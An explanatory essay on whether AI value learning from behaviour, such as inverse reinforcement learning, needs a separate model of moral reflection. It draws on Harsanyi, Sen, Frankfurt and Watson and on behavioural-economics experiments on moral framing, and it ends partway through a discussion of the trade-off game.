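# Must moral reflection be modelled separately when human values are inferred from behaviour?

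## What does it mean to infer values from behaviour?

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value from evidence, instead of pursuing a goal a programmer specified in advance. Most of the evidence is behaviour, because behaviour is plentiful. The best-known family of methods is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward function that would explain a person's observed actions. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how good it is to that person. But people also judge their own actions, and sometimes keep doing what they judge to be wrong. Whether a model of their values needs a separate part for that judgement is an open question, and it contains several distinct questions.

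In a blog post, *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2013) imagines an ethicist who reads Peter Singer's argument against eating factory-farmed meat, along with the objections and replies, and concludes that eating it is wrong. She teaches and endorses the argument, then buys a cheeseburger at the university cafeteria, perhaps feeling somewhat bad about it. Suppose an observer has a record of ten of her dinners, seven burgers and three plates of lentils, and must write down what she values. The observer could conclude that she cares more about burgers than about animals, and that her lectures don't reflect her values. The observer could also conclude that she cares more about animals but has a weak will, or that she cares about both in roughly the proportion her dinners show.

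The ethicist is invented, but people like her are common enough. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) surveyed 573 American professors. It found that 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy. In a sample of that size, this gap could easily be chance. Across all groups, 27% of those who rated meat-eating bad had eaten it at that meal. These answers are self-reported and probably flattering. Among people who claimed to eat one meat meal a week, 21% reported meat at their last evening meal, when accurate counting would give at most 14%.

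Regina Rini, another philosopher, doubted in a comment on Schwitzgebel's work that people who rate meat-eating as bad but still eat meat are being inconsistent. None of the respondents who gave meat-eating the harshest rating had eaten meat the evening before, though only twelve gave that rating. Those who rated it bad and had eaten it anyway mostly thought it only somewhat or slightly wrong, and everyone does slightly wrong things now and then. Her reading fits most of these people, but it fits the ethicist in the cafeteria less well, because she says outright that eating her burger is wrong.

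### From dinners to a reward function

An IRL researcher would start with the reward function, R. It takes a situation s and an action a and returns a number:

R(s, a) = how good action a is to her in situation s

For the dinners, two numbers will do, one for the burger and one for the lentils. Numbers do not eat, however, so the model also needs something that turns them into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this the planner, p, and write

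p(R) = π

where π is her policy, meaning what she does in each situation. All her rationality goes into p, and so do her biases and errors. A taste for beef belongs in R and a weak will belongs in p. Much of the disagreement about moral judgement comes down to where in this equation it should go, if it goes in at all.

Most IRL work does not try to learn p. It assumes a planner called softmax choice, or Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are chosen more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the standard form, which for a simple one-off choice is

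P(a | R) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(a′))

The sum runs over all the options a′ open to her, and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. Suppose the burger is worth 1 to her and the lentils 0. With β at 0, she picks the burger half the time. With β at 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and with β at 5, more than 99% of the time. If an action has later consequences, its long-run value replaces R(a).

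The formula does not specify what the randomness represents. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with an older tradition in econometrics that arrived at the same formula. Economists attribute the randomness to things the chooser can see and the observer cannot. On their reading, every choice is the best one for the chooser at that moment, so the ethicist's burger cannot be a lapse. Bayesian IRL, an early and influential version of IRL, treats the randomness as error, so the burger could be a lapse.

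Inference then runs the model backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

The probability of a reward function given her choices is proportional to how well it predicts them, times how plausible it was beforehand. For example, two reward functions might start out equally plausible, one putting the burger ahead by 1 and the other putting the lentils ahead by 1. With β at 1, each burger she chooses multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e, about 2.72, and each plate of lentils divides them by e. Seven burgers and three plates of lentils leave odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the observer is now 98% sure that she prefers burgers. If the gap can be any size, the best fit puts the burger ahead by about 0.85, which predicts that she chooses it at almost exactly seven dinners in ten, as she did.

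That calculation left out her lectures, but it could have included them. Jeon and colleagues treat almost any human signal, including a spoken sentence or a hand on the off switch, as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, provided the observer can say what the options were and what each implies for behaviour. The observer would then have to explain both the lecture against meat and the burger with a single R, although they pull it in opposite directions. The observer would probably infer a smaller gap and allow for more noise, which is a strange way to describe someone who knows quite well what she thinks.

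Some limits on inferring values from behaviour also have nothing to do with morality. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of someone's policy does not determine how to divide it between planner and reward. Researchers usually get around this by assuming that people are roughly rational, and Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) relax the assumption for people who start out badly and improve. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their results might help with an ethicist who is slowly learning to cook without meat. They are less obviously useful for one who changed her mind about eating meat but still eats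 it, because the learner in their model pursues a single reward throughout.

A fitted reward also doesn't show why someone made a choice. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the rewards these methods produce generally have no explicit link to particular human values or ethical principles. The 0.85 could reflect a mild liking for beef with no moral qualms, or a strong liking worth 2 minus guilt worth 1.15.

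### Narrow and ambitious value learning

For many purposes, a model of people's preferences need not include what they think they ought to do. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred travellers' route preferences from recorded trips on a road network of about 200 million states. Routes predicted from the learned rewards exactly matched the driver's route about 50% of the time, compared with about 43% for a hand-designed baseline. Some of those drivers surely believe they ought to have taken the bus, but a route finder can be useful without modelling that belief.

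The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two kinds of learner in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A narrow learner picks up the goals a person is pursuing in a limited task, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. An ambitious learner tries to learn her preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough that it could go on pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. Rohin Shah adds, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, that copying the person is not enough because the system is supposed to do better than she does by her own standards.

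A system that imitates the ethicist serves her burgers on seven evenings in ten, which leaves nobody worse off than before. A system that maximises the reward inferred from her dinners serves burgers every evening, because burgers have the higher inferred reward and the error reading treats the lentils as mistakes to be corrected. But if she chose lentils on the three evenings when she managed to act on her convictions, the second system has eliminated the choices that reflected her convictions.

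Christiano thinks the ambitious project is very hard, partly because people give inconsistent answers to questions such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others, and he doubts that there is always a unified fact about what someone wants. He also thinks the narrow approach could go further than it first appears to. People have some clear goals, such as staying in control of the AI systems they deploy, that a system could learn without settling the hard cases. But the boundary between the two approaches is less clear than their names suggest, since even a product as narrow as a meal planner has to deal with the ethicist's dinners.

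### Three things "separate component" can mean

The statement that moral judgement is a separate component of human values can mean any of three things. The prediction claim is that a model forecasts a person's actions better if it includes a separate term for how right or wrong she thinks an action is. The process claim is that moral choice uses its own mental process, distinct from the one that weighs price and taste. The standard claim is that anyone trying to serve her should use her moral judgement to decide how much her other motives count. Each claim can be true while the other two are false, and they need different evidence. For example, experiments that ask people for their personal norms and then observe their choices help test the prediction claim but provide little evidence about the standard claim. The sections below discuss the three claims in order.

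The professors' moral ratings of meat-eating help predict what they ate, but this doesn't show that moral reflection is a separate process. Of those who rated eating meat as bad, 27% had eaten it at dinner, against 47% of the rest. A single process that weighs wrongness along with everything else would produce that pattern. The ratings also might deserve no authority at all. Schwitzgebel and Rust describe a "rationalization view", on which a reflective person's attitudes shift to match her behaviour. On that view, people who like steak come to think steak is fine, so their opinion would predict very well whether they eat it but would be useless for judging whether they should.

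A moral feeling can come from a separate process without having to be modelled separately or having authority for the person who feels it. Suppose a man who left a strict religion years ago still feels guilty when he works on a Sunday, and neuroscientists find that this guilt has its own machinery. He does not believe that Sunday work is wrong, so a term for his moral beliefs would add nothing to a forecast of his weekends. A reward function that scores Sunday work low would be enough. Kaj Sotala makes the general point in *Desiderata for a model of human values* when he discusses a proposal to give each person one reward function. He says that the single reward could stand for the combined output of several valuation systems in the brain, though he still criticises the proposal for leaving no room for inner conflict. The man's guilt also lacks authority for him, since he regards it as a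 leftover and would be glad to lose it.

The standard claim can be true even if the other two are false. Schwitzgebel and Rust also describe a "motivationally ineffectual discovery view", on which reflection uncovers moral truths but does not change behaviour. On this view, an ethicist who concludes that eating meat is wrong eats as much of it as she would have if she had never read Singer. Her verdict does not help predict what she eats, and she may have reached it with the same faculties she uses for non-moral reasoning. She can still think that an assistant ought to act on her verdict rather than her appetite, and the fact that she eats meat does not refute her.

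### Moral motives and reflective moral evaluation

One more distinction cuts across these claims. The twinge the ethicist feels in the cafeteria queue is a moral motive: a wish to do the right thing, present at the moment of choice and competing with hunger. A modeller can write it into the reward function as one more quantity,

R(a) = taste(a) + w·m(a)

where m(a) is how right or wrong she takes the action to be and w is how much that moves her. Reflective moral evaluation is a considered judgement of whether one's own motive, choice or way of life is right. One of the things it can be about is w. She may think, on a quiet evening, that her scruples ought to win more often than they do. That is a meta-preference, a preference about her preferences, and it has no place in the formula, which records how much her scruples move her and not how much she would like them to.

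Two people can eat the same dinners and have the same w, yet judge their own behaviour differently. One is ashamed of the seven burgers, while the other agrees with Rini that an occasional slight wrong is compatible with a decent life, and has considered her own w and thinks it about right. Schwitzgebel's ethicist, a stranger case, tells a student, "It is morally wrong of me to eat this delicious cheeseburger," and then explains that her job is to assess arguments, not to live by them. She has condemned the act, then considered her failure to act on that verdict and excused it.

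The goals a person endorses on reflection can vary too. In the discussion under Shah's post, a commenter named Lukas reported identifying with "my reflective life goals" far more than with the goals an observer would infer from Lukas's behaviour, such as comfort and the esteem of others. Shah replied that reflective goals, too, may depend on which convincing moral arguments a person happens to have heard. Lukas thought that was broadly right, but hoped that the most important goals would rarely depend on this.

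## Why have moral judgements been set apart from preferences?

Economists and philosophers separated moral judgements from preferences mostly to address questions of justice, welfare and free will, and they drew the distinction differently. John Harsanyi gave each person two preference rankings, one of them impartial. Amartya Sen added a ranking of preference rankings. Harry Frankfurt described desires about desires, and Gary Watson replied that the important difference is between wanting something and thinking it worth having. A simple mathematical result counts against all four accounts, because it shows that a single utility function can represent any consistent set of choices, including moral ones.

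### Harsanyi's two kinds of preference

Harsanyi, an economist, published his version in 1955, in an article on how to judge the welfare of a whole society. A person's subjective preferences are the ones they actually have, with all their self-interest and partiality. Their ethical preferences are the ones they would have if they judged impartially. Harsanyi gave impartiality an exact meaning: imagine an equal chance of landing in the position of anyone in the society, with that individual's tastes as well as their income. Someone who maximises expected utility and judges societies in this way will rank them by average utility,

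average utility = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

where U₁ is the utility of the first person and n is the number of people.

Suppose a landlord with two tenants compares two tax systems. The first gives the landlord a utility of 10 and each tenant 2, while the second gives the landlord 6 and each tenant 5. The landlord's subjective preference is for the first system, where their own utility is higher, but their ethical preference is for the second, where average utility is higher (5.33 against 4.67). Harsanyi thought a person in this position could disapprove of the first system and still fight for it, which he considered morally regrettable but not illogical.

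The calculation depends on comparing one person's utility with another's, which many economists of the time thought had no scientific basis. It also assumes utilitarianism, so it would misdescribe a landlord who objects to the first system because it breaks a promise to the tenants. Nor does it settle how the landlord should vote when the two rankings conflict. According to a blog essay, *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen considered the two rankings an advance but pointed out that they give no basis for choosing between them in such cases.

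### Sen's commitment and rankings of rankings

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) starts from the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 remark that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth thought the typical person of his century was in fact "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", but he considered the assumption good enough for studying war and trade. Sen found much the same picture of people in the economics of the 1970s, where each person had a single preference ordering. That ordering was supposed to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done, and describe what they choose (passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Sen wrote that someone who has no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool".

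Sen's main example of how they diverge is the difference between sympathy and commitment. Suppose you learn that strangers are being tortured. If the knowledge makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and helping them makes you feel better. If you feel no worse, but think the torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment. The ethicist could order lentils for either reason. If thoughts of the slaughterhouse would spoil her burger, she acts from sympathy, and an economist can simply record that she would enjoy the burger less than other people do. If she would have fully enjoyed the burger but orders lentils anyway, she acts from commitment. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* quotes Sen as saying that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

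To describe such a person, Sen proposed ranking the rankings themselves. A small example shows how this works. Add fish to the cafeteria menu, and suppose that fish is best for the ethicist's health and burgers are worst. She then has three rankings of the same three dishes:

| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one she acts on | burger | fish | lentils |
| The one that serves her welfare | fish | lentils | burger |
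| The one she thinks most moral | lentils | fish | burger |

Of the three rankings, she would most like to choose by the moral one, then the welfare one, then the one she acts on now. She prefers the welfare ranking to the one she acts on partly because it agrees with the moral ranking on two of the three comparisons, since both put fish and lentils above the burger. The ranking she acts on disagrees with the moral one on all three.

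A colleague could have the same three rankings of dishes but rank the one he acts on above the other two. He would order the same meal as her every day, even when the kitchen had run out of something. But she would take a pill that removed her taste for beef, and he would refuse it.

An economist who insisted on one ranking could try to combine the three by giving each dish one point for a first place, two for a second and three for a third, with the lowest total winning. If the ranking she acts on and the moral ranking count equally, every dish scores four points and the ethicist comes out indifferent between burgers, fish and lentils, which badly misdescribes her. If the welfare ranking counts too, fish wins with five points, against six for lentils and seven for the burger, although she neither orders fish nor thinks it the most moral choice. Other weights could produce other winners,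 but the economist would need a reason for choosing them, and the ranking of rankings was meant to supply that reason.

The idea also covers mild, everyday wishes. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more", said by someone who would rather have a ranking that puts the vegetarian dish first. The essay adds that such a wish can affect behaviour, since someone may order the vegetarian dish because they want to be a person who orders it. Sen did not claim to know how often this happens. He expected the importance of commitment to vary between fields, and he said that observing choices alone could not establish how important it is, because the evidence must also come from introspection and discussion. He also left open how economists should judge welfare once they give up the single ordering. Silva-Leander (2011) took up that problem in a draft paper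 by dropping the assumption of self-interest from the theory that infers preferences from choices.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave preferences about preferences a compact notation in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974). He treated preference as a relation between propositions. "She eats a burger" is a proposition, and so is "she prefers eating a burger to eating lentils", so she can have preferences about the second as well as the first. If B stands for eating the burger, L for eating the lentils and ≻ for "is preferred to", the ethicist's position is

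B ≻ L, and (L ≻ B) ≻ (B ≻ L)

A person can prefer a burger to lentils and also prefer to have the opposite preference. Jeffrey's own example was a smoker who would rather smoke than abstain but wishes it were the other way round. The two preferences don't contradict each other because they are about different things. The notation uses the same relation to rank lunches and preferences, so it doesn't include a second faculty.

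Frankfurt gave the difference much more weight. His 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*, alongside a critical essay by Watson) argues that someone is a person because they care which of their desires moves them to act. A desire about one's desires is a second-order desire. Frankfurt's example of the simplest kind is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so as to understand it. The doctor has no wish to take the drug and may even arrange to make taking it impossible. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to determine what one does.

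Frankfurt compares two addicts who both crave the drug and always give in. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he gives in against his own wishes. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also desire to abstain, but has no wish about which desire he acts on. A wanton can be clever and plan carefully how to get the next dose, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by the desires that move him. Frankfurt adds a third addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it began to fade. An observer who had only a record of doses could not tell the three apart.

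Frankfurt says in a footnote that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance and that people can form them capriciously. A salesman who wishes his conscience would interfere less with his work, for example, has a second-order volition. Frankfurt therefore separates endorsement from desire, whether or not the endorsement is moral. The ethicist's verdict on meat is both an endorsement and a moral judgement, but she could have either without the other.

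David Lewis used the same structure to define valuing in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), where he argued that to value something is to desire to desire it. His example is a thoughtful addict who desires the high but does not value it, because he does not desire to desire it. Lewis added that something is a value if people would value it after imagining it as fully as they could. This is close to ideal-adviser theories, on which what is good for someone depends on what a better-informed version of them would want. On Lewis's account, the ethicist values eating lentils as long as she wants to want them, whatever she actually eats.

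### Watson's objection

In his 1975 essay *Free Agency*, Watson asks why a desire should have special authority because it is about another desire. Suppose the ethicist wants the burger, wants her scruples to override that desire, and also wants to stop being the sort of person who worries about her scruples. The second and third desires only add to the number in conflict, and she could be as indifferent to which one prevails as Frankfurt's wanton is to which of his cravings does. A desire at a fourth level would not settle the conflict either.

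Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so no further question about it remains. Watson replies that this is arbitrary. If being decisive just means refusing to go up another level, it doesn't explain why the person should stop at this one.

Watson instead distinguished a person's values from the motives that move them to act. For him, a person's values are the principles and aims that they would set out, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as those of a good and defensible life. Values and motives form two systems that overlap a great deal but are not identical. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, even though he sees nothing good in doing so. The distinction is partly a claim about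 psychology, because Watson thinks that appetites and evaluations are independent sources of motivation.

His account fits the way people actually deliberate. When the ethicist read Peter Singer's argument, she asked whether people should eat factory-farmed meat, not which of her desires she wanted to act on. Once she decided that eating it is wrong, she also wanted not to act on her desire for burgers, but that wish came from her verdict, as does whatever authority it has. Watson also accounts for leftover guilt, like that of the man who no longer believes Sunday work is wrong. His own example is a person raised to shun divorce. He attributes such guilt to habit and considers it no more a part of the person's values than hunger is.

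Watson thought that some pleasures are valuable only because people have appetites for them. Someone who lived on tasteless capsules and never felt hungry again would, in his view, have lost something. So the ethicist's pleasure in a burger may well be among her values, even if she thinks the suffering of cattle matters more.

Charles Taylor, in an essay in the same volume, clarified part of the contrast by distinguishing two kinds of conflict between desires. A person who is hungry but wants to swim before lunch has two desires that happen to clash that day, and a different schedule could satisfy both. A soldier who wants to be brave but is tempted to run away can't satisfy both desires on any schedule, because being brave partly means refusing to run. Taylor thinks people judge some of their desires to be base or cowardly, and not only inconvenient. A list that records only how much someone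 wants each thing would not show this difference.

Watson's view has difficulties too. He grants that valuing something partly consists in being disposed to pursue it, and that never being inclined to act on a supposed value would count against a person's having it. He concludes that it will not be easy to tell valuing from wanting by looking at behaviour. The ethicist's three lentil dinners in ten are some evidence that she holds the value in question, which would be harder to attribute to someone who ate burgers at all ten. People can also have a settled system of values that is not their own. In his 1982 introduction, Watson objects that the indoctrinated citizens of *Brave New World* might have second-order volitions that work perfectly well, and he admits in a footnote that the same objection applies to his own essay.

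Frankfurt returned to this regress several times. *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) compares deciding which desire to stand behind with checking a sum. A careful person may add up the figures two or three times and then stop, and stopping is not arbitrary if they are confident that another check would give the same answer. In the same way, a commitment is decisive when the person believes that further inquiry would not change their mind. This is a good answer to the charge that any stopping point is arbitrary. It also moves Frankfurt some way towards Watson, because the regress now ends with a belief about where further inquiry would lead, and that looks more like a judgement than another desire. *The Faintest Passion* (1992) relies instead on satisfaction, meaning that the person has no restless wish to change their inner state. Satisfaction ends the regress without adding another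 desire, but the citizens of *Brave New World* are very content too, so contentment is weak evidence that a commitment deserves authority.

### Can one ranking do all the work?

Many economists would answer that none of this requires more than one ranking. Sen summarised their reasoning with some sarcasm. A person who chooses x when they could have had y reveals a preference for x, and economists then define the person's utility by assigning higher numbers to preferred options. As long as the person is consistent, they will appear to maximise their utility, whether they are an egoist, a "raving altruist" or a militant.

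The mathematics behind this is sound. Suppose someone always takes the burger when there is one and the fish when there is not. An economist can assign 3 to the burger, 2 to the fish and 1 to the lentils, and the rule "choose the highest number" reproduces every choice. For a strict vegetarian, the lentils get the 3. More generally, suppose an observer knows what a person would pick from every possible menu drawn from a finite set of options. If removing options the person would not have picked never changes their choice, numbers like these always exist, whether the person acts from greed, habit or a sense of duty.

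Some moral rules break the consistency condition. A diner who on principle never takes the most indulgent dish will choose lentils when the only other dish is a burger, but will choose the burger once a steak is added to the menu. No single ranking of the dishes fits both choices. An economist can reply that the burger is a different option when it is the most indulgent dish than when it is second to a steak, and then one ranking fits. But if the economist may always split an option in two when a choice looks inconsistent, no choice can count as inconsistent, and the theory rules nothing out. Sen noticed a related difficulty with ordinary behaviour. People like variety and their tastes change, so it is hard to say whether someone who eats a burger on Monday and lentils on Tuesday has been inconsistent.

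A theorist can often put whole moral theories into the same form. Someone who accepts a duty to keep promises may refuse to break one even to stop two strangers from breaking theirs, which doesn't look like the pursuit of a goal. But the theorist can write her a ranking that puts a world where she breaks a promise below one where two strangers break theirs. Each person then has a different ranking, with their own broken promises near the bottom. Philosophers call this consequentialising, and it works for a wide range of duties but less well for acts that go beyond duty. A ranking can put giving away half one's income above giving away a tenth, but the theorist needs something else to mark where duty ends.

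The philosopher Daniel Hausman offers a more appealing version of the single ranking, because he does not define preferences by choices. Erik Angner's *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) summarises Hausman's view as the claim that preferences in economics are, and should be, total subjective comparative evaluations. These are judgements that one thing is better than another once the person has taken everything into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, though it notes that in everyday speech the word can mean favouring something or ranking options for choice. If preferences are total, moral reasons help determine them, along with taste, price and health. It then makes no sense to ask whether the ethicist followed her preferences or her morals, because her preferences already take her morals into account.

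The answer to Sen differs for the two versions. The revealed-preference version shows only that numbers can represent a person's choices, so it is suited to just one of the four uses on Sen's list, describing those choices. Suppose a committed vegetarian who loves beef is assigned a 3 for lentils and a 1 for the burger. An economist who read those numbers as her welfare would conclude that she enjoys lentils more, or is better off with them, when she has given up something she likes. Hausman's version avoids this mistake, and so meets Sen's objection about welfare, because a person can judge an option better overall without thinking it better for themselves. It is also a reasonable account of how many people make up their minds.

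Hausman's view has more trouble explaining the ethicist. If she judges the burger better after taking everything into account, including the cattle, then her choice follows from her preferences, and other considerations outweighed her moral verdict. But she may think that she had already taken everything into account when she decided for lentils, and that she then ate the burger anyway. On Hausman's view, her choice would then have to be some sort of slip between judgement and action, which is hard to believe when it happens at seven dinners out of ten. Watson can explain her behaviour more easily, because he never assumed that a person's overall judgement usually settles what they do.

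A defender of the single ranking can still use Jeffrey's notation, which allows options such as "taking the pill that removes my taste for beef". The ethicist will rank that option above staying as she is, while also ranking the burger above the lentils for today. One ordering now contains her preference about her preferences, so the existence of such preferences does not prove that people need two orderings. But suppose a friend has the complete list and must order lunch for her. The friend can see that she prefers the burger today and that she would rather not prefer it, but cannot tell from the list which preference to follow. To decide, the friend needs a view about which of her preferences has authority, the question Frankfurt and Watson were arguing about.

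Angner rejects both parts of Hausman's thesis. He argues that economics does not need the kind of explicit definition of preferences that Hausman wants, although he thinks Hausman has described one useful model of the theory. This seems right for an economist who only wants to reproduce choices already on record, since the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices whatever they mean. The numbers are less helpful when the menu changes. If the cafeteria starts to sell burgers made from lab-grown beef, none of the old numbers applies to the new dish, and an economist who knows only that the ethicist chose burgers over lentils cannot say how much she will want it. Someone who also knows that she loves the taste and objects to the killing can make a good guess.

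## Do models predict choices better with a moral term?

Behavioural economists have tested whether people's moral views help predict their choices, mostly with small sums of money, because an experimenter can control exactly who gets how much. Their first utility functions contained only payoffs and worked well enough that a moral term seemed unnecessary. In a series of later experiments, they observed choices that no such function can produce.

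### Utility functions over payoffs

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, starts with some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about their own money would give nothing, but many give something, and the gifts cluster at zero and at half the sum. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 dictators who gave away 30.8% on average. All of them had correctly answered a question about which choice would earn them the most, so confusion doesn't explain the giving.

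Economists explained such gifts with social preferences, meaning utility functions that include other people's payoffs. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the best-known one in 1999. It assumes that people dislike inequality:

uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n−1)]·Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n−1)]·Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is the person's own payoff, n is the number of people, and the sums run over everyone else. The weight α measures how much the person minds having less than others, and β how much they mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α.

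For a dictator with $10 and a β of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 and an equal split is worth 5, so this dictator splits the money. With a β of 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6, so the dictator gives the stranger nothing. Gifts between nothing and half are never the single best choice, which fits the two clusters rather well. The formula also covers the ultimatum game, where the second player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. An offer of $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − 6α to that player, so anyone with an α above one third rejects it.

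Other economists added a concern for efficiency, meaning the total that everyone receives. In experiments by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, pure self-interest accounted for 68% of the choices, a dislike of inequality for 75%, and a positive concern for everyone's payoff for 97%. However, a function with adjustable weights can fit choices more easily than one with none.

All these functions assign the same utility to two options with the same payoffs, whatever the experimenter calls them and whatever other options are available.

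John List's 2007 experiment is a clear counterexample. Dictators had $10, recipients had $5, and the dictators could give up to $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50, which left both players with $7.50. List then let another group of dictators either give money or take $1 from the recipient. The most common choice was now to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. Some people evidently give when keeping everything is the meanest option, and stop giving when there is a meaner one. They resemble the diner who never takes the most indulgent dish, and no single ranking of payoffs fits their choices.

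Some dictators will even pay $1 to leave the game. In a $10 game, a dictator who leaves has $9 and the stranger has nothing. Staying and keeping everything would have given the dictator $10 and the stranger nothing, which is better under Fehr and Schmidt's formula for any β below 1.

Social-preference models also mispredict choices in lying experiments. In a game that Uri Gneezy introduced, a sender knows how much each of two options pays and tells a receiver which one is better for the receiver. Later researchers arranged the payoffs so that a lie would benefit both players equally. Capraro and Perc (2021) point out in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* that every social-preference model then predicts that everyone will lie, yet a significant proportion of senders told the truth.

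Context and wording also affect choices. Players in the ultimatum game accept a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves more often when the proposer's only alternative was 10 and 0 than when it was 5 and 5. They reject offers more often when the instructions call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff". People also cooperate at different rates in the same game depending on whether the experimenter calls it the community game or the Wall Street game.

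A defender of payoff-based functions could reply that, in the last example, the name may change what players expect their partners to do, and so which choice pays best. This doesn't explain the behaviour of the lying sender, or of the ultimatum player who already has the offer in hand. But wording effects are less consistent than a short list of examples suggests. Some researchers found dictators more generous when the instructions described the choice as taking from the other player, but several other teams did not find this effect.

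### The Trade-Off Game

In *Do the Right Thing*, Capraro and Rand (2018) designed a game to separate a dislike of inequality, a concern for efficiency and a wish to do what is right. One player chooses between two options for three people. The equitable option gives everyone 13 cents. The efficient option gives the chooser 15 cents, the second person 23 and the third 13, for a total of 51 cents instead of 39. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the equitable option is worth 13 to the chooser and the efficient one 15 − 4α − β, so someone who dislikes inequality enough takes the equitable option. The formula does not include the names of the options.

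Capraro and Rand varied which option was called "be nice". In the "give" version, all three people start with 13 cents, and the chooser can "be nice" by moving to the efficient option. In the "equalize" version, they start with 15, 23 and 13 cents, and the chooser can "be nice" by giving up 2 cents to restore equality. The participants, recruited on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, also played either the dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either keeps 10 cents or gives it up so that the other player receives 20.

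The second game tests why people are generous. If they dislike inequality, generous people should lean towards the equitable option under either set of names. If they care about the total payoff, they should lean towards the efficient option. If they want to do the right thing, they should pick whichever option has the favourable name.

| Second game (participants) | Favourable name on | Chose equitable option | Generosity of those who chose it | Generosity of those who chose efficient option |
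|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (498) | equitable | 47.2% | 49.1% | 22.7% |
| | efficient | 5.6% | 14.5% | 36.3% |
| Dictator game (379) | equitable | 49.2% | 40.1% | 18.7% |
| | efficient | 9.3% | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| Dictator game, "fair" and "generous" (263) | equitable | 55.3% | 36.7% | 18.6% |
| | efficient | 22.9% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Dictator game with taking (275) | equitable | 48.2% | 39.6% | 14.2% |
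| | efficient | 13.9% | 8.9% | 26.7% |

Generosity here means the share of people who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, or the share of the money that dictators gave or left to the stranger. In all eight rows, the people who chose the favourably named option were more generous, so the correlation reversed when the names were swapped. The evidence is weakest in the second row, where only about 14 people chose the equitable option and the difference could be due to chance (p = .09).

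The third experiment in the table replaced "nice" with "more fair" or "more generous", and the result held. The last one addressed the possibility that some people simply prefer doing something to doing nothing. Its dictators could take money from the stranger, so the generous choice was to do nothing.

In a separate survey, Capraro and Rand asked 369 people which option was morally right. In the equalize version, 76.8% named the equitable option, and in the give version, 86.4% named the efficient one. Another experiment, with 496 people, tested whether the names affected choices by suggesting what most players do. Participants saw the choices of five earlier players, four of whom had chosen the same way. When those four had chosen the equitable option, 65.9% of participants took it in the equalize version and 11.7% in the give version. When the four had chosen the efficient option, those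 shares were 53.6% and 16.2%. The names affected choices much more than the example of other players did.

Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, identified three problems with Capraro's earlier design. First, the efficient option paid the chooser 2 cents more than the equitable one, so a selfish player would choose it and also give nothing to strangers. In the equalize version, such players alone could have produced the link between following the name and being generous, whereas in the give version they would have hidden part of it. Second, choosing the favourably named option always meant actively changing the starting position. Third, because both options had names, it was unclear whether people were drawn to the good one or repelled by the bad one.

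Tappin and Capraro corrected all of these problems in a preregistered experiment with 801 participants, 784 of whom provided usable data. The chooser now got 13 cents either way, and the instructions didn't mention a starting position. Only one option had a moral name, which was "be generous", "be ungenerous", "be fair" or "be unfair", depending on the version. The other was called "Option 2".

The names still affected choices. When they favoured the efficient option, 69.2% of people chose it, compared with 39.9% when they favoured the equitable one. Good names attracted people about as strongly as bad names put them off. People who chose the option favoured by the names had again given more of their 10 cents in the dictator game. They had given 3.40 cents, against 2.38 for the others, when the names favoured the equitable option, and 3.19 against 2.53 when the names favoured the efficient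 one.

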